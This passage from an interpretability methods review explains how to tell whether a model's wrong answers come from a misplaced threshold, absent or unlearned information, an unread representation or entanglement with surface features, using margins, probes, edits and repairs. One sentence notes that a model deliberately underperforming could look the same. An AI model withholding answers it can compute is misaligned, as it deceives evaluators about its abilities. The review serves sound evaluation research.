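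*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example that shows why to check the margins first. Suppose the label is 0 or 1 and the hidden state contains it exactly. The logit for answer 0 is always 0, and the logit for answer 1 is −2 when the label is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The model always answers 0, so it gets every item labeled 1 wrong, while a probe gets them all right. The margin between the two logits also reveals the label, so the fault is the threshold, but someone who compared only the probe with the answers could conclude that the distinction is unread.

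When a task has more than two answers, there is no single margin to rank, but one can train the same kind of classifier on the answer logits and on the final hidden state, then compare them on the same items. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this for Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, on prompts that paired names with tasks. They found no detectable advantage for the hidden state on the 193 test items that the fully trained model got wrong, but they could have missed one because they had only 20 training examples per class.

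A partly trained model can look like a clear case of an unread distinction when a threshold problem is still possible. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied how Pythia-6.9B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". After 512 training steps, a probe for whether the subject was singular or plural was close to perfect, while the model's own choices were at chance. Probes on the prompt's tokens alone were near chance, so the words alone didn't explain the first probe's success. But the model's choices were scored only by which verb form had the higher logit. A constant preference for singular verbs would also give 50%, so ruling out the threshold explanation would require the AUC of the margins.

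### An invented case

The numbers in this case are invented. A model judges 2,000 arguments, half of them valid, and the surface feature is whether the conclusion is plausible. The classifier and probe scores are accuracies on held-out items.

| Measurement | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.51 |
| Margin AUC | 0.53 |
| Input classifier | 0.88 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 0.58 |
| Probe on the model | 0.91 |
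| The same probe on new surface forms | 0.89 |
| Accuracy on congruent and incongruent items | 0.51 on both |
| Answers changed by edits inside the readout space | 24 points more than random edits |
| Answers changed by edits to the probe's directions outside it | 1 point more than random edits |

The 95% interval for accuracy runs from 0.49 to 0.53, so the model is at most a few points above chance. The margin AUC of 0.53 is slightly higher than a model with no ability would usually get on 2,000 items, so the margin may carry a little information about validity. If the margins for both classes follow bell curves of equal width, even the best threshold would give only about 52% accuracy, so the threshold isn't the main problem.

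The input classifier succeeds, so the information is unlikely to be absent from the input. The probe scores 33 points higher on the trained model than on the untrained network, which suggests the model has learned something about validity. The probe's accuracy hardly falls on new surface forms, so what the model learned is probably not just a cue in the wording. The model is equally accurate on congruent and incongruent items, so there is no sign that its answers follow plausibility.

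Edits inside the readout space change many answers, which shows that edits at this layer can affect answers, but edits to the directions that encode validity have almost no effect on them. The best explanation is that validity is unread, at least for the directions and layer tested. Deliberate underperformance can produce the same results, because a model that withholds a verdict can also have a decodable distinction that its answers don't reflect.

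Changing one or two results changes the explanation. If the margin AUC were 0.88, a misplaced threshold would explain the near-chance score, and moving the threshold would raise accuracy to about 80%.

If the input classifier had scored 0.50 and the probe still scored 0.91, the distinction would still be present in the input. The probe's score would show that the hidden states separate the classes, and they can get that information only from the input. The classifier would have been too weak to find it. If the probes on both networks had also scored 0.50, the distinction would probably be absent, but not certainly.

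If the probe scored 0.58 on the model, as it does on the untrained network, the model probably would not have learned the distinction, though nonlinear probes and other positions would still be worth trying. If the untrained network scored 0.91 instead, we would lose the evidence that the model had learned the distinction, but this would not show that it hadn't. If only the score on new surface forms fell, for instance to 0.52, the probe might have learned a cue in the original wording. Fitting a new probe to balanced items in the new forms would test whether validity can be decoded there too.

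Two of these results would have to change to point to entanglement. Suppose accuracy is 100% on congruent items and 2% on incongruent ones, which still averages 51%, and the margin AUC is 0.71. This would happen if validity shifted the margin by ±1, plausibility shifted it by ±3.05, and random noise had a standard deviation of 1. Among equally plausible conclusions, the AUC would then be 0.92.

Reversing the validity component in this model would move each margin by 2 but change only about 2% of the answers. The number of changed answers would be similar to that in the unread case, so the margins are needed to tell the two cases apart.

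### Repair as a further test

An explanation also predicts which repair should work. Villuri and colleagues predicted that a fitted constant should repair a miscalibrated model, while a misaligned model should need a repair that uses the hidden states. In their third regime, where probes recover no more information than the margin does, neither repair should help.

| Repair | Explanation it should help with | How it can work for the wrong reason |
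|---|---|---|
| Fitted threshold | Mis-set threshold | In an entangled model, it can recover up to half of the loss |
| Better input | Absent | Clearer evidence can strengthen a signal that the model uses too weakly |
| Training on labels | Unlearned | Training can connect existing information to the answer |
| New readout | Unread | The readout can learn the task itself |
| Removal of the surface component | Entangled | The edit can move the threshold |

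Results from the speech models provide some evidence that a repair helps more when it matches the diagnosed problem. Peng and Nuchged found that the three cases with the largest decision-rule gaps also gained the most from correcting the option logits.

Training on labels is the least specific repair, because it can change every part of the model. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that vision-language models fail on fine visual details that their internal representations still contain, and that fine-tuning improves the models' performance. Success after training therefore doesn't show that the model hadn't already learned the distinction. Training can also teach the answer format, which produces a quick early gain. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* recommends scoring only the answer tokens to separate this gain from learning the task.

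A new readout can succeed even when the network beneath it has learned nothing. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only the output layer of a network with random weights. It reached 92.3% accuracy at judging whether sequences of parentheses were balanced, although the significance of that figure depends on what share of the test sequences were balanced. The same method reached only 0.4% on new modular addition problems, so random layers are not enough for every task. Fitting the new readout to an untrained copy of the model shows how much of the improvement depends on the trained layers.

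Borrowing a readout avoids fitting one to the task's labels, but it can mislead. He and colleagues took hidden states from an early version of Pythia-1B and applied the output head from the end of training. Accuracy on verb agreement rose from 80.0% to 92.5%. When they rotated the borrowed head to match the early one as closely as possible, so that the two used similar coordinates, accuracy fell to 56.6%. The gain may therefore have depended on how the two sets of coordinates happened to align.

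In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) used two probes, one for the right answer and one for the answer the model was about to give. They shifted each hidden state until the second probe's scores matched the first's, and accuracy improved. Because the first probe was trained on correct labels, some of the improvement may come from what the probe learned about the task.

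Some of the repaired gap may also come from a preference against one option. On questions about social bias, "undetermined" was right about half the time, but Llama-3.1-8B chose it only 13% to 27% of the time, while the probe chose it 38% to 51%. Correcting the option logits for that preference would show how much of the gap remains.

Steering can supply the answer more directly. On the name-and-task prompts, Ravulapalli and Chadha steered Pythia-1.4B towards the correct answer, the probe's answer or a random direction. At step 8,000 of training, steering towards the correct answer fixed 239 of 298 errors, steering towards the probe's answer fixed 56, and steering in a random direction fixed 12. The 239 fixes show that the edit could change the output, but the experimenters had provided the right answer.

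Counting only the repaired errors also leaves out any new errors the edit causes. Applying the probe-guided edit to all items lowered accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%, so it must have introduced more errors than it fixed. By the end of training, the same method raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

The effect of removing a surface component should also be checked on all items. In the syllogism study, for example, the edit to Qwen2.5-32B mostly moved errors from incongruent items to congruent ones.

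### Mixed causes

A model can have more than one of these problems. Qwen2.5-Omni, one of Peng and Nuchged's speech models, got 52.7% of the CREMA-D recordings right. A better rule for its option logits could add 20.7 points, and a classifier with access to the full hidden state could add another 13.8. The correction without labels recovered 13.9 of those 20.7 points. When a model has more than one problem, it makes sense to repair the one nearest the output first and then measure what remains.

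These gaps are averages over a test set, so they don't show why the model failed on a particular item. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated what share of a model's errors occur even though its hidden states contain the necessary visual evidence. They asked two vision-language models about the color, material or shape of objects and probed their hidden states for evidence of the right answer.

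Because the probe makes mistakes, the researchers calculated bounds on the share of errors in which the model has the evidence. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and the probe finds evidence in 60 of them, in 20 when the researchers blur the relevant objects, and in 90 when they highlight those objects.

The method assumes that the probe finds nothing in at least 80% of cases where evidence is missing. The probe found nothing in 40 of the 100 errors, so evidence was missing in at most 40/0.8 = 50 of them and present in at least 50. The method also assumes that the probe detects evidence in at least 90% of cases where it is present. The probe detected evidence in 60 errors, so evidence was present in at most 60/0.9 ≈ 67. Evidence was therefore present in 50% to 67% of the errors.

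The estimates for the real models were 84.4% for LLaVA-1.6-7B (lower bound 77.5%) and 70.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (lower bound 61.0%). The bounds depend on the assumption that altered images are a conservative guide to the probe's mistakes. The category also covers any failure after encoding, including entanglement.

Veikherman and colleagues then increased the models' attention to the relevant object. This corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it had not. That supports the diagnosis, although the images in which the probe found evidence may also have been easier.

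### Diagnosis with limited access

An evaluator who sees only the model's text output can still measure accuracy within each class, change the order of the options, add worked examples and compare congruent with incongruent items. These tests can reveal many output faults and dependence on surface features. Testing the input requires no access to the model. Repeated sampling can estimate the margin, but a strong preference requires many samples. With a margin of 5, the model would answer NO only about once in 150 samples.

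Text output can't reliably show whether a model never learned a distinction or learned it but doesn't use it when answering. If the provider allows fine-tuning, the number of labeled examples the model needs to improve gives some evidence, especially when compared with the number it needs to learn an invented rule of similar difficulty.

Log-probabilities give the margins directly if the interface returns both answer tokens. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, hidden states added little information beyond the margins, but in the speech model Phi-4-MM they added a lot beyond the option logits. A low margin AUC therefore can't show whether the information is missing from the hidden state or lost on the way to the logits.

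With access to a model's full weights, one can run every test in the procedure and compare related versions of the model. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) examined Cloe, a model converted so that each weight takes one of three values. A probe on Cloe's final hidden states scored 26.19% on four-option exam questions, compared with 43.76% for the same kind of probe on the model before conversion.

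The researchers had first checked the probe on artificial data, where it scored 100% when the answer was present and about chance when it wasn't. They concluded that the conversion had removed much of the information. But the probe was linear and used only the final layer, so it could have missed information in other forms or at earlier layers. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) similarly cautions that when its probes of averaged image features fail, the information may still be present.

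### What a published claim should report

Several of these studies recommend reporting more than accuracy. Villuri and colleagues recommend comparing accuracy with the margin and with answers corrected for the model's preferences. He and colleagues recommend reporting the model's own choices, a probe's results along with its score before training, and the results of applying other checkpoints' readouts to the same states. Peng and Nuchged recommend measuring the answer, logits and hidden state at the same token.

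A reader needs the following to check a diagnosis:

- The exact prompt, answer tokens and scoring rule, with the number of items and independent groups.
- Accuracy within each class, the AUC of the margins, and accuracy after fitting a threshold on separate items, all with confidence intervals.
- How the researchers assigned the labels, what input reached the model, and how well a classifier did on that input with and without the part that determines the label.
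- The type of probe, the layers and positions it used, and how the researchers chose them without the test items.
- The same probe's scores on simple input features and on several untrained networks.
- Probe scores on new surface forms, and the model's accuracy and margins for every combination of class and surface feature.
- The layer, position, rank and size of each edit, with changes in both answers and margins, and the effects of random edits and whole-state replacement.
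- The effect of any repair on all items, including those the model originally got right.
- The explanations that the results don't rule out.
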